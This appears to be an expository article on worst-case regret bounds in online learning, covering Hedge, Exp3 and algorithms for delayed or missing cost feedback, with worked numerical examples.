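# Worst-case regret bounds for agents that act before learning the full costs of their actions

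## What is regret, and what can an agent not know when it acts?

Regret measures the performance of an agent that makes the same kind of decision many times. It is the agent's total cost minus the total cost that a chosen standard of comparison, such as always taking the same action, would have incurred over the same period. Regret is used in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns while it acts. The field's main results are regret bounds, which are proofs that the regret of a given algorithm stays below a given number whatever the costs turn out to be. The basic results do not assume that the costs come from a probability distribution or that the future resembles the past.

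Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 compared the utility of an action with that of the best action in the same state of the world. The name apparently comes from John Milnor, and Savage disliked it because it seemed to him "charged with emotion". In 1957, James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games in which the player sees every move of the opponent, and gave a randomised algorithm whose average regret approaches zero over time. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, Baños studied the harder case in 1968, in which the player sees only its own payoff, and computer scientists later rediscovered that problem.

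### The repeated game

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) represents the basic game as a table of costs, each between 0 and 1. The table has a row for each of the K actions and a column for each of the T rounds (T is the horizon). In each round the agent picks a row, incurs the cost in that row and the current column, and then receives some feedback.

Under full-information feedback, the agent sees the whole column, including the costs of the actions it did not choose. An investor is roughly in this position, since the next day's prices show how every stock did. Under bandit feedback, the agent sees only the entry for the action it chose. For example, a doctor who gives a patient one treatment does not learn how the others would have worked. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, because a gambler who plays one of K machines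 learns only what that machine pays.

This table is adapted from Chi's lecture slides *Multi-arm bandits* (2023), with each reward subtracted from 1 to give a cost.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Action 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Action 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

An agent that plays actions 1, 2, 3 and 1 in turn has a total cost of 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 3.1. The best fixed action, action 3, has a total cost of 1.6, so the agent's regret is 1.5. An agent that happened to pick the lowest cost in every column would have a total cost of 1.1 and a regret of −0.5, so an agent with zero regret is still 0.5 above the lowest possible cost.

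In symbols, write c_t(a) for the cost of action a in round t and A_t for the action the agent takes. Regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σ_t c_t(A_t) − min_a Σ_t c_t(a).

The second term is the comparator's cost. In this section the comparator is the best single action in hindsight, but the definition works for any other. Orabona writes regret as a function of the comparator and calls an algorithm "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than T (is sublinear) against every fixed comparator. He starts with a fixed comparator because when costs come from one unchanging distribution, the best strategy is a single choice, so it is natural to measure the gap to that choice. The same measure is then used for arbitrary costs, though he concedes that it is no longer clear in that case that a single fixed choice is a good competitor.

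An algorithm's worst-case regret is its largest regret over all possible tables of costs. Minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve for a given K and T. A proof that some algorithm's worst-case regret is at most X gives an upper bound on minimax regret, and a proof that every algorithm has regret of at least Y on some table gives a lower bound. When the two bounds match up to a constant factor, the problem is essentially solved.

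The mechanism that sets the costs is conventionally called the "adversary", even if it is weather or a market and involves no intent to harm the agent. An oblivious adversary fills in the whole table of costs before the game starts. An adaptive adversary fills in each column after seeing the agent's earlier actions, as a spammer does after studying what a filter let through. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that regret is harder to interpret in the adaptive case. The formula evaluates the comparator on costs that arose in response to the agent's own actions, but an agent that had followed the comparator from the start might have met different costs. Policy regret, covered in a later section, accounts for this.

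### Why the agent has to randomise

If an agent is deterministic, its history determines its next action, so an adversary that knows the algorithm can predict each action by running it in advance. With two actions, the adversary can assign a cost of 1 to the action the agent is about to take and 0 to the other. The agent's total cost over T rounds is then T. Exactly one action has a cost of 1 in each round, so the two actions' total costs add up to T, and the better action's total is at most T/2. The agent's regret is therefore at least T/2, which grows linearly with T.

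The lower bound on regret grows with the number of actions. Chi shows that with K actions, the costs of all actions over all rounds still add up to T, so the cheapest action costs at most T/K and the regret is at least T(1 − 1/K). For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, that is 9,000. The adversary does not need to be adaptive, since it can simulate a deterministic agent before the first round.

The construction fails if the agent randomises, because the adversary must set the column before the agent draws its action, although it may know the exact probability of each action. If the agent tosses a fair coin between two actions, assigning a cost of 1 to either one adds only 1/2 to the agent's expected cost.

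The agent needs a random draw because its list of actions is finite. Orabona opens with a game in which the agent guesses a number between 0 and 1, and its cost is the squared distance to the adversary's number. A deterministic agent that always guesses the average of the past numbers has regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T, about 41 for T = 10,000, even if the adversary moves after seeing the guess. The agent can hedge by guessing a value in the middle, which has a moderate cost whichever number the adversary picks. With K separate actions there is no middle action, so the agent has to hedge by assigning probabilities to the actions and drawing one at random.

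### Hedge: learning when every cost is visible

Hedge, also known as exponential weights, is the standard algorithm for full-information feedback. Several people found it independently. Seldin cites Vovk (1990) and Littlestone and Warmuth (1994), while *Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* (2024) credits Freund and Schapire (1997).

1. Give every action a weight of 1, and choose a learning rate η > 0.
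2. In each round, draw an action with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Pay the cost, look at the costs of all K actions, and multiply the weight of each action a by exp(−η c_t(a)).

An action's weight is thus exp(−η × its total cost so far). Actions with low total cost come to hold most of the probability, but no action's probability ever reaches zero. The learning rate η controls how fast the agent commits to low-cost actions. If η is too high, an adversary can draw the agent to an action and then raise that action's cost, and if it is too low, the agent keeps choosing actions that have long looked bad.

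The proof follows W, the sum of all the weights, which starts at K. Let p_t(a) be the probability of action a in round t, and let m_t = Σ_a p_t(a) c_t(a) be the agent's expected cost in that round. Step 3 multiplies W by Σ_a p_t(a) exp(−η c_t(a)). Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, puts this factor at no more than exp(−η m_t + η²/8). Write M for the sum of the m_t over all rounds. After T rounds,

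W ≤ K · exp(−ηM + η²T/8).

On the other side, W is at least as large as any one of the weights in it. If C* is the total cost of the best action, then W ≥ exp(−ηC*). Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

M − C* ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The left side is the expected regret. The first term on the right comes from not knowing at the start which action is best, and the second comes from responding to each round's costs only after incurring them. The two terms are equal at η = √(8 ln K / T), where the bound becomes √(T ln K / 2).

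For K = 10 and T = 10,000, ln K is about 2.30 and the bound is about 107, or roughly 0.01 units of cost per round. The learning rate is about 0.043, so an action whose total cost is 100 higher than another's has about 1/73 of the other's weight. Seldin works through a simpler proof that replaces Hoeffding's lemma with the inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2. The resulting bound is √(2T ln K), which is twice as large, or about 215 here. The simpler inequality matters below because it still works when the numbers exceed 1.

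No algorithm can do much better than Hedge in the worst case. Suppose the adversary sets each cost in the table to 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. Every algorithm then has an expected total cost of T/2, because past costs don't help predict the next one. But the best row in hindsight is the luckiest of K rows, and its expected total falls below T/2 by an amount that approaches √(T ln K / 2) as T and K grow. Hedge therefore matches the lower bound down to the constant, which Seldin calls an extremely rare case. The match is exact only in the limit. With ten rows and 10,000 rounds, a normal approximation puts the luckiest row about 77 below the mean, while the formula gives 107.

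### Exp3: learning from one cost per round

Under bandit feedback the agent cannot carry out Hedge's third step, because it does not know the costs of the actions it did not take. Exp3 ("exponential weights for exploration and exploitation") fills the gap with an estimate. After taking an action, the agent divides the cost it observed by the probability with which it took that action, and records zero for all the others:

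ĉ_t(a) = c_t(a) / p_t(a) if the agent took action a, and 0 otherwise.

It then updates the weights exactly as Hedge does, with ĉ_t in place of c_t.

Recording zero for an unseen cost is wrong in any single round, but the estimate is right on average. Suppose an action costs 0.6 and the agent takes it with probability 0.1. One time in ten the agent records 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, and nine times in ten it records 0, so the average is 0.6, the true cost. In general, if an action has cost c and the agent takes it with probability p, the expected estimate is p × (c/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = c. Statisticians call this method importance weighting; it gives rarer observations more weight. The estimate is unbiased for every action in every round, even actions the agent rarely takes.

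The drawback is that the estimates are noisy. In the example, the recorded value is either 0 or 6, although the cost can never exceed 1. The mean square of an estimate can be as large as 1/p, which grows without limit as p shrinks, so at first sight the proof seems to fail.

The argument runs as before, with W now the sum of weights built from estimates. Hoeffding's lemma no longer applies with its η²/8, since the estimates can be far above 1, so the simpler inequality takes over; it holds for every x ≥ 0. For each action a, the result is

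Σ_t Σ_b p_t(b) ĉ_t(b) − Σ_t ĉ_t(a) ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) Σ_t Σ_b p_t(b) ĉ_t(b)².

In expectation, the first sum on the left is the agent's total cost, because the probability cancels the division. The second is the true total cost of action a, because the estimates are unbiased. On the right, the mean square of each estimate is at most 1/p_t(b), and the formula multiplies it by p_t(b), so the product is at most 1. Summed over K actions, the noise in each round is therefore at most K. The estimates can vary most for actions the agent rarely takes, but the formula gives those actions correspondingly little weight. Seldin calls this step "the bandit magic".

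The expected regret is therefore at most (ln K)/η + ηKT/2, and setting η = √(2 ln K / (KT)) makes this bound √(2TK ln K). For K = 10 and T = 10,000 it is about 679, against 107 for Hedge. Seeing one cost instead of ten multiplies the bound by a little over six, with a factor of √K from the missing information and a factor of 2 from the cruder inequality. The agent also has to learn more cautiously. At its learning rate of about 0.0068, an action whose estimated total cost is 100 higher than another's still has about half the other's weight.

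Both algorithms, as described, require T in advance to set η. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that Exp3 with a learning rate that shrinks over time has a regret bound of 2√(TK ln K) even when T is unknown. In the example, this bound is about 960.

There is a limit to what any bandit algorithm can do. Over T rounds the agent must take at least one of the K actions no more than T/K times, here 1,000 times. If that action is cheaper than the rest by a small constant times √(K/T), then 1,000 noisy observations are too few to notice reliably, and the agent loses that advantage in most of the T rounds. The loss is of order T × √(K/T) = √(TK). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi turn this into a theorem with an explicit constant, √(TK)/20. In the example that is only about 16, so the constants leave plenty of room, but the growth in T is settled: √T is the right rate for adversarial costs, with or without full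 information. (Stochastic costs, drawn from a fixed distribution for each action, are easier. There the regret against the action with the lowest mean can grow as slowly as ln T.)

The remaining factor of √(ln K) between the bounds can be removed. Tsallis-INF, an algorithm that Audibert and Bubeck introduced in 2009, replaces the exponential weights with a rule that lowers an action's probability more slowly, as the inverse square of its suitably shifted estimated cost. Actions that look bad keep more probability, so their estimates are less noisy, and the regret is of order √(TK). The gain matters mostly when there are many actions. With the constants in Orabona's proof, the best learning rate gives a bound of 2√(2TK), which is about 894 in the example and is lower than the Exp3 bound only when K is at least 55.

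### What a regret bound leaves open

The agent's total cost is the comparator's cost plus the regret, and the theorems bound only the regret. If the best of ten actions costs 200 over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's expected cost is at most 307. If the best action costs 9,500, the bound is 9,607, so the guarantee can hold even when the total cost is high. Kasy (2025), in the lecture slides *Adversarial online learning*, describes this as being "guaranteed to do well if anyone can do well". He then asks whether a regret bound should console Bertrand Russell's chicken, which the farmer feeds every day until the day he wrings its neck. The chicken's regret is zero if every action available to it leads to the same outcome.

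An agent can also have no regret against a weak comparator while missing an easy way to do better. Suppose one action costs 0 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds, and a second action does the reverse. Each fixed action has a total cost of T/2, so an agent with that total cost has zero regret, even though alternating between the actions would have reduced its cost to 0. Regret against stronger comparators, such as ones that change action over time, is harder to keep small.

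The bounds above assume that no round can cost more than 1. If a round can cost up to L, the bounds scale with L. Orabona, for example, states the Exp3 guarantee as L√(2TK ln K). This is only a change of units when costs fluctuate in the ordinary way. But if a rare disaster can cost as much as a thousand normal rounds, the bound in the example becomes 679,000, which gives almost no useful guarantee about normal operation.

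The bounds of 107 and 679 are on expected regret, averaged over the agent's own random draws, so the regret in a single run can exceed them. For Hedge the difference is fairly mild. Each round's actual cost differs from its expectation by less than 1, so by a standard concentration argument (Azuma's inequality), adding √(T ln(1/δ) / 2) to the bound gives a guarantee that fails with probability at most δ. At δ = 1% this adds about 152, so an unlucky run might have a regret near 260.

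With Exp3, however, noisy cost estimates make occasional runs with very large regret a real concern, and a bound on the average doesn't rule them out. The original version mixed in some uniform exploration to keep the probabilities away from zero, but Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that the variance of an action's estimated total cost can still be of order T^(3/2). The standard deviation is then of order T^(3/4), or 1,000 in the example, which is much larger than the √T regret the algorithm is supposed to achieve.

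Their remedy is a variant called Exp3.P. It works with gains (1 minus the cost), mixes in uniform exploration, and adds a small bias of β/p to every action's estimated gain in each round, whether or not the agent took that action. The bias is largest for rarely taken actions, whose estimates are the least reliable, so with high probability the algorithm does not underestimate a good action's gain by much. Its regret is at most 5.15√(TK ln(K/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 1%, this comes to about 4,280 in the example. The bound still grows as √T, but it is more than six times the bound on Exp3's expected regret, and a user with only 10,000 rounds might reasonably find it too weak to be useful.

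High-probability bounds also help with adaptive adversaries. The proof for Exp3 bounds the pseudo-regret, which is the agent's expected total cost minus that of the action whose expected total cost is lowest. Against an oblivious adversary, this equals the expected regret. Against an adaptive one, the best action can vary from run to run, and the pseudo-regret may be smaller than the expected regret. For example, if the costs are fair coin flips, every algorithm has zero pseudo-regret because all actions have the same mean, but the expected regret against the action that happens to have the lowest total cost grows like √T. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi average the Exp3.P bound over all values of δ to get a bound on expected regret that also holds against adaptive adversaries. This bound is about 2,680 in the example.

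### Four ways for a cost to be unknown

In the basic game, the only thing the agent doesn't know when it chooses is the current column, and it learns at least the entry for the action it chose immediately afterwards. Agents making real decisions often have less information than this, and different gaps in their information undermine different parts of the theory.

The cost of an action may arrive late. A doctor who judges a treatment by five-year survival has to treat many more patients before the first result comes in. The delay doesn't change the table of costs or the comparator, but Hedge and Exp3 have to draw their actions from weights that omit the most recent rounds. The natural measure of the damage is the total delay, which is the number of rounds the agent waits for each decision's cost, summed over all decisions.

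An agent may also never observe the cost of its action, a setting modeled by partial monitoring. For example, a seller who names a price learns whether the buyer accepted but not how much more the buyer would have paid, so the seller never learns how much revenue was lost. Exp3 needs an observed cost to divide by a probability, so here the agent has to reconstruct costs from the signals it does get. In some games, those signals don't contain enough information to do this.

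An action's costs can fall on later rounds. Seldin contrasts treating a series of different patients, where one patient's treatment has no effect on the next, with treating the same patient repeatedly, where each treatment changes the condition that the next one must address. In the second case, the entries of the table depend on the rows the agent chose earlier. An agent can see every cost promptly and still not know what an action costs, because part of that cost is recorded under a different action. Ordinary regret gives the wrong answer here, so policy regret replaces it.

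Finally, an action may have a permanent cost. Hedge and Exp3 learn by giving every action some probability, starting at 1/K for each of the K actions. If one of ten actions leads to a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover the lost value, the agent has a 10% chance of entering it in the first round, before it has learned anything. If the trap costs 1 in every round from then on and some other action always costs 0, the expected regret is at least T/10, which is linear in T.

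## How much regret does late feedback add?

A web advertising system must choose an advertisement for each new visitor before learning whether the previous visitors clicked. In the simplest model, every cost arrives exactly d rounds late. The agent incurs the cost of its action in round t immediately but learns the amount only at the end of round t + d, so d = 0 is the basic game. The running example keeps K = 10 and T = 10,000 and adds a delay of d = 100.

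### Taking turns: the interleaving method

An agent can handle a fixed delay of d rounds by running d + 1 copies of an ordinary algorithm in turn. With d = 100, copy 1 acts in rounds 1, 102, 203 and so on, and copy 2 in rounds 2, 103, 204 and so on. The cost of copy 1's first action arrives at the end of round 101, just before its next turn. Each copy therefore plays a game without delay, but only for T/(d + 1) rounds, or about 99 here.

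If the copies run Hedge, each has a regret of at most √(T ln K / (2(d + 1))) against the best action in its own rounds, which is about 10.7. No single action can have a lower total cost than the copies' separate best actions combined, so the agent's overall regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets:

(d + 1) · √(T ln K / (2(d + 1))) = √((d + 1) T ln K / 2).

This is about 1,078 in the example, against 107 without delay. The delay multiplies the bound by √(d + 1), or about ten.

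Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, credit the method to Weinberger and Ordentlich, who showed in 2002 that it is optimal under full information. The matching lower bound comes from an adversary that changes the costs only once every d + 1 rounds. The agent must choose all its actions in each block of d + 1 rounds before any cost from that block arrives. The game is then equivalent to one without delay that has T/(d + 1) rounds and costs of up to d + 1. Scaling the lower bound for the basic game in this way gives √((d + 1) T ln K / 2) again.

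Under bandit feedback, interleaved copies of Exp3 have regret of order √((d + 1)KT ln K), or about 4,800 if constants are dropped. With the constant √2 from the Exp3 proof, each copy's regret over its 99 rounds is at most 67, which is a weak guarantee. The lower-bound argument also fails because, as Joulani and colleagues point out, the agent can gain extra information from a block of rounds with identical costs. With ten actions and 101 rounds, it can try every action ten times, and once the feedback arrives it knows the cost of every action in the block. So it was unclear in 2013 whether bandit algorithms could do better than interleaving.

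### Why random costs are easier

The main contribution of Joulani and colleagues was to extend interleaving to unequal delays and to any algorithm with a suitable regret bound. Their method, BOLD, gives each decision to a copy that isn't waiting for feedback, and creates a new copy if all of them are waiting. It therefore needs σ_max + 1 copies, where σ_max is the largest number of outstanding observations, meaning past decisions whose feedback has not yet arrived. If the original algorithm has a regret of at most f(T) without delay, and f is concave (it grows ever more slowly, as √T does), then BOLD has an expected regret of at most

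(σ_max + 1) · f(T / (σ_max + 1)).

When f grows as √T, this multiplies the bound by √(σ_max + 1). Some harder games have regret of order T^(2/3), for which the factor is only the cube root of σ_max + 1.

The added regret depends on how many observations are missing at once, which can be much smaller than the longest delay. If the first cost arrives thousands of rounds late and all the others arrive immediately, two copies are enough. Random delays are also manageable, even if a few are extremely long. For independent delays with a mean of 100, a bound in the same paper shows that the expected value of σ_max over 10,000 rounds is at most about 180.

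If each action's costs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. The agent can use a single copy of its algorithm and keep a queue of unused observations for each action. When the algorithm picks an action with a stored observation, the agent gives the algorithm that observation without using up a real round. When the queue is empty, the agent keeps taking that action until one of its costs arrives. One random observation of an action is as good as any other, so the algorithm runs exactly as it would without delay.

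The extra regret comes from the rounds in which the agent repeats a poor action while waiting for feedback. For each action, this is at most the number of its observations outstanding at one time, multiplied by the gap between its mean cost and the best action's. If nine of the ten actions each cost 0.1 more on average than the best one, a delay of 100 adds at most 100 × 9 × 0.1 = 90 to the regret, however long the game lasts. An adversary can add much more regret because it can change the costs in every block, so the agent's information is always out of date.

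Joulani and colleagues believed this contrast was qualitatively right but had matching lower bounds only for full information. Later work on bandit feedback showed that an agent can avoid most of the multiplicative increase in regret even when costs are adversarial.

### Using each cost when it arrives

Interleaving wastes a lot of information, since each copy in the example learns from only one observation in 101. The obvious alternative is to run a single copy and update it whenever a cost arrives.

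Quanrud and Khashabi (2015), in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, showed that this works for two standard full-information algorithms with no real changes. Online gradient descent is for continuous choices; it moves a point a short way in the direction that would have lowered the last cost. Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds random noise to each action's total cost and takes the action with the lowest result. The regret of both is of order √D, where D is the total delay. (Quanrud and Khashabi count immediate feedback as a delay of 1, so their √D corresponds to √(T + D) when immediate feedback counts as 0, as it does here.)

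An existing analysis of follow-the-perturbed-leader compares the agent with a "prophet" that runs the same algorithm but sees every cost immediately. The same comparison works for Hedge. Let σ_t be the number of observations outstanding at the start of round t. The prophet has multiplied each action's weight by up to σ_t factors that the agent doesn't have yet, and each factor is at least exp(−η). The prophet's probability of choosing any action is therefore at least exp(−ησ_t) times the agent's, and so at least 1 − ησ_t times. The agent's expected cost in round t is then at most ησ_t higher than the prophet's.

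An observation that arrives d_t rounds late is outstanding at the start of exactly d_t rounds, so the σ_t add up to D. Adding the prophet's own regret, which is just the usual Hedge bound, gives

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8 + ηD.

With the best learning rate, this bound is of order √((T + D) ln K). *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (György and Joulani, 2020) credits Quanrud and Khashabi with the first bound of this kind for unequal delays. When every delay is d, D is about dT, so the order is the same as for interleaving. But this simple proof gives a larger constant, so the bound in the example is about 3,040 instead of 1,078.

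The method helps when delays are uneven. Suppose a server outage holds back the feedback from 500 consecutive rounds until the last of those rounds, while every other cost arrives immediately. BOLD needs 500 copies, so its bound is about 3,390 with constants dropped. The total delay D is only 124,750, so √((T + D) ln K) is about 557. The outage affects 5% of the rounds, but BOLD keeps dividing the data among 500 copies after the outage ends, unless it happens to reuse the same few.

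The best learning rate depends on D, which the agent usually doesn't know in advance. The next section covers ways around this. If the average delay stays bounded as the game gets longer, D grows in proportion to T and the regret still grows as √T.

### Why K and d add instead of multiplying

*Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) mainly studies groups of agents that share observations over a slow network. It also shows that a single bandit agent with a fixed delay d has minimax regret of order √((K + d)T), up to logarithmic factors, compared with √(K(d + 1)T) for interleaving. In the example, this reduces the number under the root from 10.1 million to 1.1 million.

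*Online EXP3 Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Bistritz, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to arbitrary delays. The agent runs Exp3. When a cost arrives, the agent divides it by the probability with which it took that action in the original round, then updates the weights. This requires each cost to be labelled with its round. The regret is of order √((KT + D) ln K). Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin found the same bound independently that year.

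To see why the two effects add, recall that in the proof for Exp3 the noise enters through the mean square of the cost estimates and contributes at most K per round. Delay enters differently. The agent's probabilities are out of date by roughly η times the missing estimates, so what counts is the average of those estimates and not their square. The average is just the true cost, which is at most 1. Each outstanding observation therefore adds about η to the expected regret, as it does under full information, and the sum to minimise is roughly

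(ln K)/η + ηKT + ηD.

There is no term in which K multiplies D. (The full proof also has to make sure that the probabilities don't change too much while a cost is outstanding, which is why the learning rate has to be small compared with the delays.)

This averaging requires the agent's current probabilities to be independent of the random draws whose costs are still missing. An adaptive adversary can break that independence because it sees the agent's draws immediately and can let them influence later costs, some of which may reach the agent before the missing ones. *No Weighted-Regret Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delays* (Bistritz, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of their work, also proves a bound for adaptive adversaries, but its delay term contains an extra factor of K. For a fixed delay, the bound is of order √(K(d + 1)T ln K), the same as for interleaving. The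 better bounds for delayed bandits in the rest of this section are for oblivious adversaries.

### The optimal algorithm for bandit feedback

The part of Exp3's regret that comes from bandit feedback still has an unnecessary factor of √(ln K). Tsallis-INF removes this factor when there is no delay. But delay behaves like a full-information problem, where the ln K is unavoidable and exponential weights are the right choice. Zimmert and Seldin (2019) combine Tsallis-INF with exponential weights in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*.

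Their algorithm belongs to a family called follow-the-regularised-leader. In each round, the agent chooses the probabilities x_1, …, x_K that minimise

Σ_i x_i L̂_i + F_t(x),

where L̂_i is the estimated total cost of action i, based on the observations that have arrived so far. Without F_t, the agent would put all its probability on the action that currently looks cheapest. The regulariser F_t is a penalty that keeps the probabilities spread out. Zimmert and Seldin use one with two parts:

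F_t(x) = −2√t Σ_i √x_i + (1/η_t) Σ_i x_i ln x_i.

Used alone, the square-root part gives a version of Tsallis-INF and the logarithmic part gives Exp3. The learning rate is 1/√t for the square-root part and η_t for the logarithmic part.

The regulariser works like a pair of brakes. If the estimated cost of an action with probability x rises by a small amount ℓ, then x falls by at most about ℓ divided by the curvature of F_t, which is

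√t / (2x^(3/2)) + 1/(η_t x).

Since the two terms add up, the probability moves less than it would with either brake alone. The proof can therefore use the square-root brake to limit the damage from noisy estimates and the logarithmic brake to limit the damage from missing ones. The noise then contributes at most √(K/t) in round t, which adds up to 2√(KT), and the outstanding observations contribute at most η_t σ_t. The regulariser also has a price of its own, because it stops the agent from committing to the best action at once. This price is at most 2√(KT) for the square roots and (ln K)/η_T for the logarithms. In total,

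regret ≤ 4√(KT) + (ln K)/η_T + Σ_t η_t σ_t.

The last two terms are the same trade-off as in delayed Hedge. The agent sets 1/η_t to √(2(σ_1 + … + σ_t)/ln K), which it can always calculate because it knows how many observations it is waiting for. The final bound is

4√(KT) + √(8D ln K),

and the agent doesn't need to know T or D in advance. By the last round of the example, 1/η_t is about 930, and the square-root brake is the stronger one only for actions with a probability below about 0.3%. Those are the actions with the noisiest estimates.

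The following table compares the orders of the bounds, with D = dT and all constants dropped.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Order of regret | K = 10, T = 10,000, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, no delay | Full information | √(T ln K) | 152 |
| Interleaved Hedge | Full information | √((d + 1)T ln K) | 1,525 |
| Exp3, no delay | Bandit | √(KT ln K) | 480 |
| Interleaved Exp3 | Bandit | √((d + 1)KT ln K) | 4,822 |
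| Exp3, updated on arrival | Bandit | √(KT ln K) + √(D ln K) | 480 + 1,517 = 1,997 |
| Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm | Bandit | √(KT) + √(D ln K) | 316 + 1,517 = 1,834 |

Most of the improvement comes from giving up interleaving. The two-part regulariser reduces the bound by only about another 8% in this example, because the delay term is by far the larger and is already correct in Exp3's bound.

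No algorithm can improve on the order of Zimmert and Seldin's bound when delays are uniform. They attribute the lower bound to the 2016 paper on cooperation, which left out the ln K. The bandit lower bound of order √(KT) still applies, because an agent without delay could always wait d rounds before using its feedback, so delay can't make the problem easier. For the second lower bound, suppose the adversary keeps the costs constant in blocks of d rounds, and the agent learns the cost of every action at the end of each block, which can only help it. This is a full-information game with T/d rounds and costs of up to d, so the regret is at least of order d · √((T/d) ln K) = √(dT ln K). The argument requires d to be at most T/ln K. The regret is at least of the order of the larger of the two bounds, which is at least half their sum, so the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant.

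The algorithm is optimal in the sense that no better bound can hold for every set of delays with the same total D. The regret can be much lower for some sets. For example, if a few delays are very large and the rest are zero, an agent does better to ignore the feedback from the delayed rounds, as the next section explains.

Short delays therefore add very little to a bandit agent's regret. The delay term grows as large as √(KT) only when the average delay reaches K/ln K rounds, which is about 4 for ten actions and 145 for a thousand. Under full information, a delay of three rounds doubles the interleaving bound. A bandit agent already learns slowly because its estimates are noisy, so being a few observations behind adds less to its regret than it would under full information.

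However, the constants matter at this scale. When they are included, Zimmert and Seldin's bound in the example is about 5,560, only 18% lower than the bound of about 6,820 for interleaved Exp3, and it still allows an average regret of more than 0.5 per round. With 100 actions the gap is larger, at roughly 10,100 against 30,500, but both bounds then exceed 10,000, the most that any agent can lose in 10,000 rounds. The theorem shows how regret grows, but with a delay of 100 its guarantee is weak unless the game lasts much longer than 10,000 rounds.

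### Converting delayed problems into immediate ones

BOLD can adapt almost any algorithm for immediate feedback to delayed feedback, but it splits the data among several copies of the algorithm. Single-copy methods use all the data, although each needed its own proof. An ideal conversion would work for any immediate-feedback algorithm and run only one copy.

Banker-OMD, which Huang, Dai and Huang introduced in *Banker Online Mirror Descent* (2023), was an earlier attempt at this for bandit problems. It largely separates the handling of delay from the rest of the algorithm's design, but applies only to online mirror descent, a family that includes Hedge and gradient descent. Its regret bounds grow as √T + √D, ignoring logarithms and problem-dependent factors.

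*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) gives a more general conversion. It applies to problems in which the agent chooses a point from a continuous range, such as a price or the division of a budget, and each round's cost is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of that point. The agent learns either the function's slope at that point or, in the bandit version, only the cost.

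Their method keeps one copy of a base algorithm and passes it the feedback in order of arrival. In every round, the agent plays the base algorithm's latest point (plus a small random shift in the bandit version). Let z_n be the base algorithm's point just before the nth piece of feedback arrives. This feedback is about an older point, z_(n−λ), where λ is the number of other pieces that arrived while it was outstanding. If G is the steepest possible slope of the cost functions, then with slope feedback the regret is at most

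(regret of z_1, …, z_T without delay) + G · Σ_n (distance from z_(n−λ) to z_n).

The first term is the base algorithm's regret in an ordinary game, with the rounds sorted by when their feedback arrived. The second term, the drift, measures how far the algorithm moved while each piece of feedback was outstanding. The delayed problem therefore becomes one with immediate feedback and a penalty for moving. Small steps keep the penalty low, since each step counts once for every observation still outstanding at the time. The number of outstanding observations, summed over all rounds, is again D, and the best step size gives a drift of order √D.

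For slope feedback, Ryabchenko and colleagues match the √T + √D bound of Quanrud and Khashabi with a simpler, unified proof. In bandit convex optimisation, they reduce the delay term to √D without needing to know the delays in advance. For n-dimensional choices, the delay term was previously of order √n · (TD)^(1/3) in a 2021 paper by Bistritz and colleagues, and √(T d_max) in a 2024 paper by Wan and colleagues, where d_max is the longest delay and the agent has to know it in advance.

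The gain depends on the pattern of delays. With a fixed delay of 100 and T = 10,000, the three terms are about 2,150, 1,000 and 1,000 (ignoring constants and the dimension), so there is no gain over the 2024 bound. In the server outage example, they are about 1,080, 2,230 and 353.

For strongly convex costs, which curve upwards at no less than a fixed rate, the delay term falls from d_max ln T to the smaller of σ_max ln T and √D. If one observation arrives 10,000 rounds late and all the others arrive immediately, the term falls from about 92,000 to about 9.

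For general convex costs, the total regret under this method is still at least of order T^(3/4), even with no delay, because the agent has to estimate a slope from a single cost. It tries a point a small distance from the one it prefers, in a random direction, and scales up the cost it observes, which gives a very noisy estimate. If the agent can instead learn the cost at two points in each round, the same conversion gives a regret of order √(nT) + √D, and Ryabchenko and colleagues show that this matches the known lower bounds.

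## What must the agent know or assume about the delays?

Exp3 with delayed updates has regret of order √((KT + D) ln K) only if the agent sets its learning rate for the correct horizon T and total delay D. It rarely knows either in advance. The proof also assumes that every cost arrives labeled with its round, that delays don't depend on the action or its cost, and that the agent can wait for any number of observations at once. Some of these assumptions are unnecessary, but dropping others raises the regret.

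### Tuning without knowing T or D

When only T is unknown, the usual solution is doubling. The agent guesses a horizon and runs the algorithm with the learning rate for that guess. If the game lasts longer, the agent doubles the guess and restarts the algorithm. The regret bound for each run grows as the square root of the run's length, so the bounds form a geometric series whose sum is at most about 3.4 times the bound for the last run.

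Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019) explain in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays* why the same trick is harder to use for D. The agent can count rounds, but it learns the length of a delay only when the feedback arrives. If the cost from round 1 arrives in round 5,001, the agent may discover only then that its guess for D has been too low for thousands of rounds. Their doubling scheme requires the agent to know each delay when it acts, which is reasonable if, for example, a laboratory quotes a turnaround time for each test.

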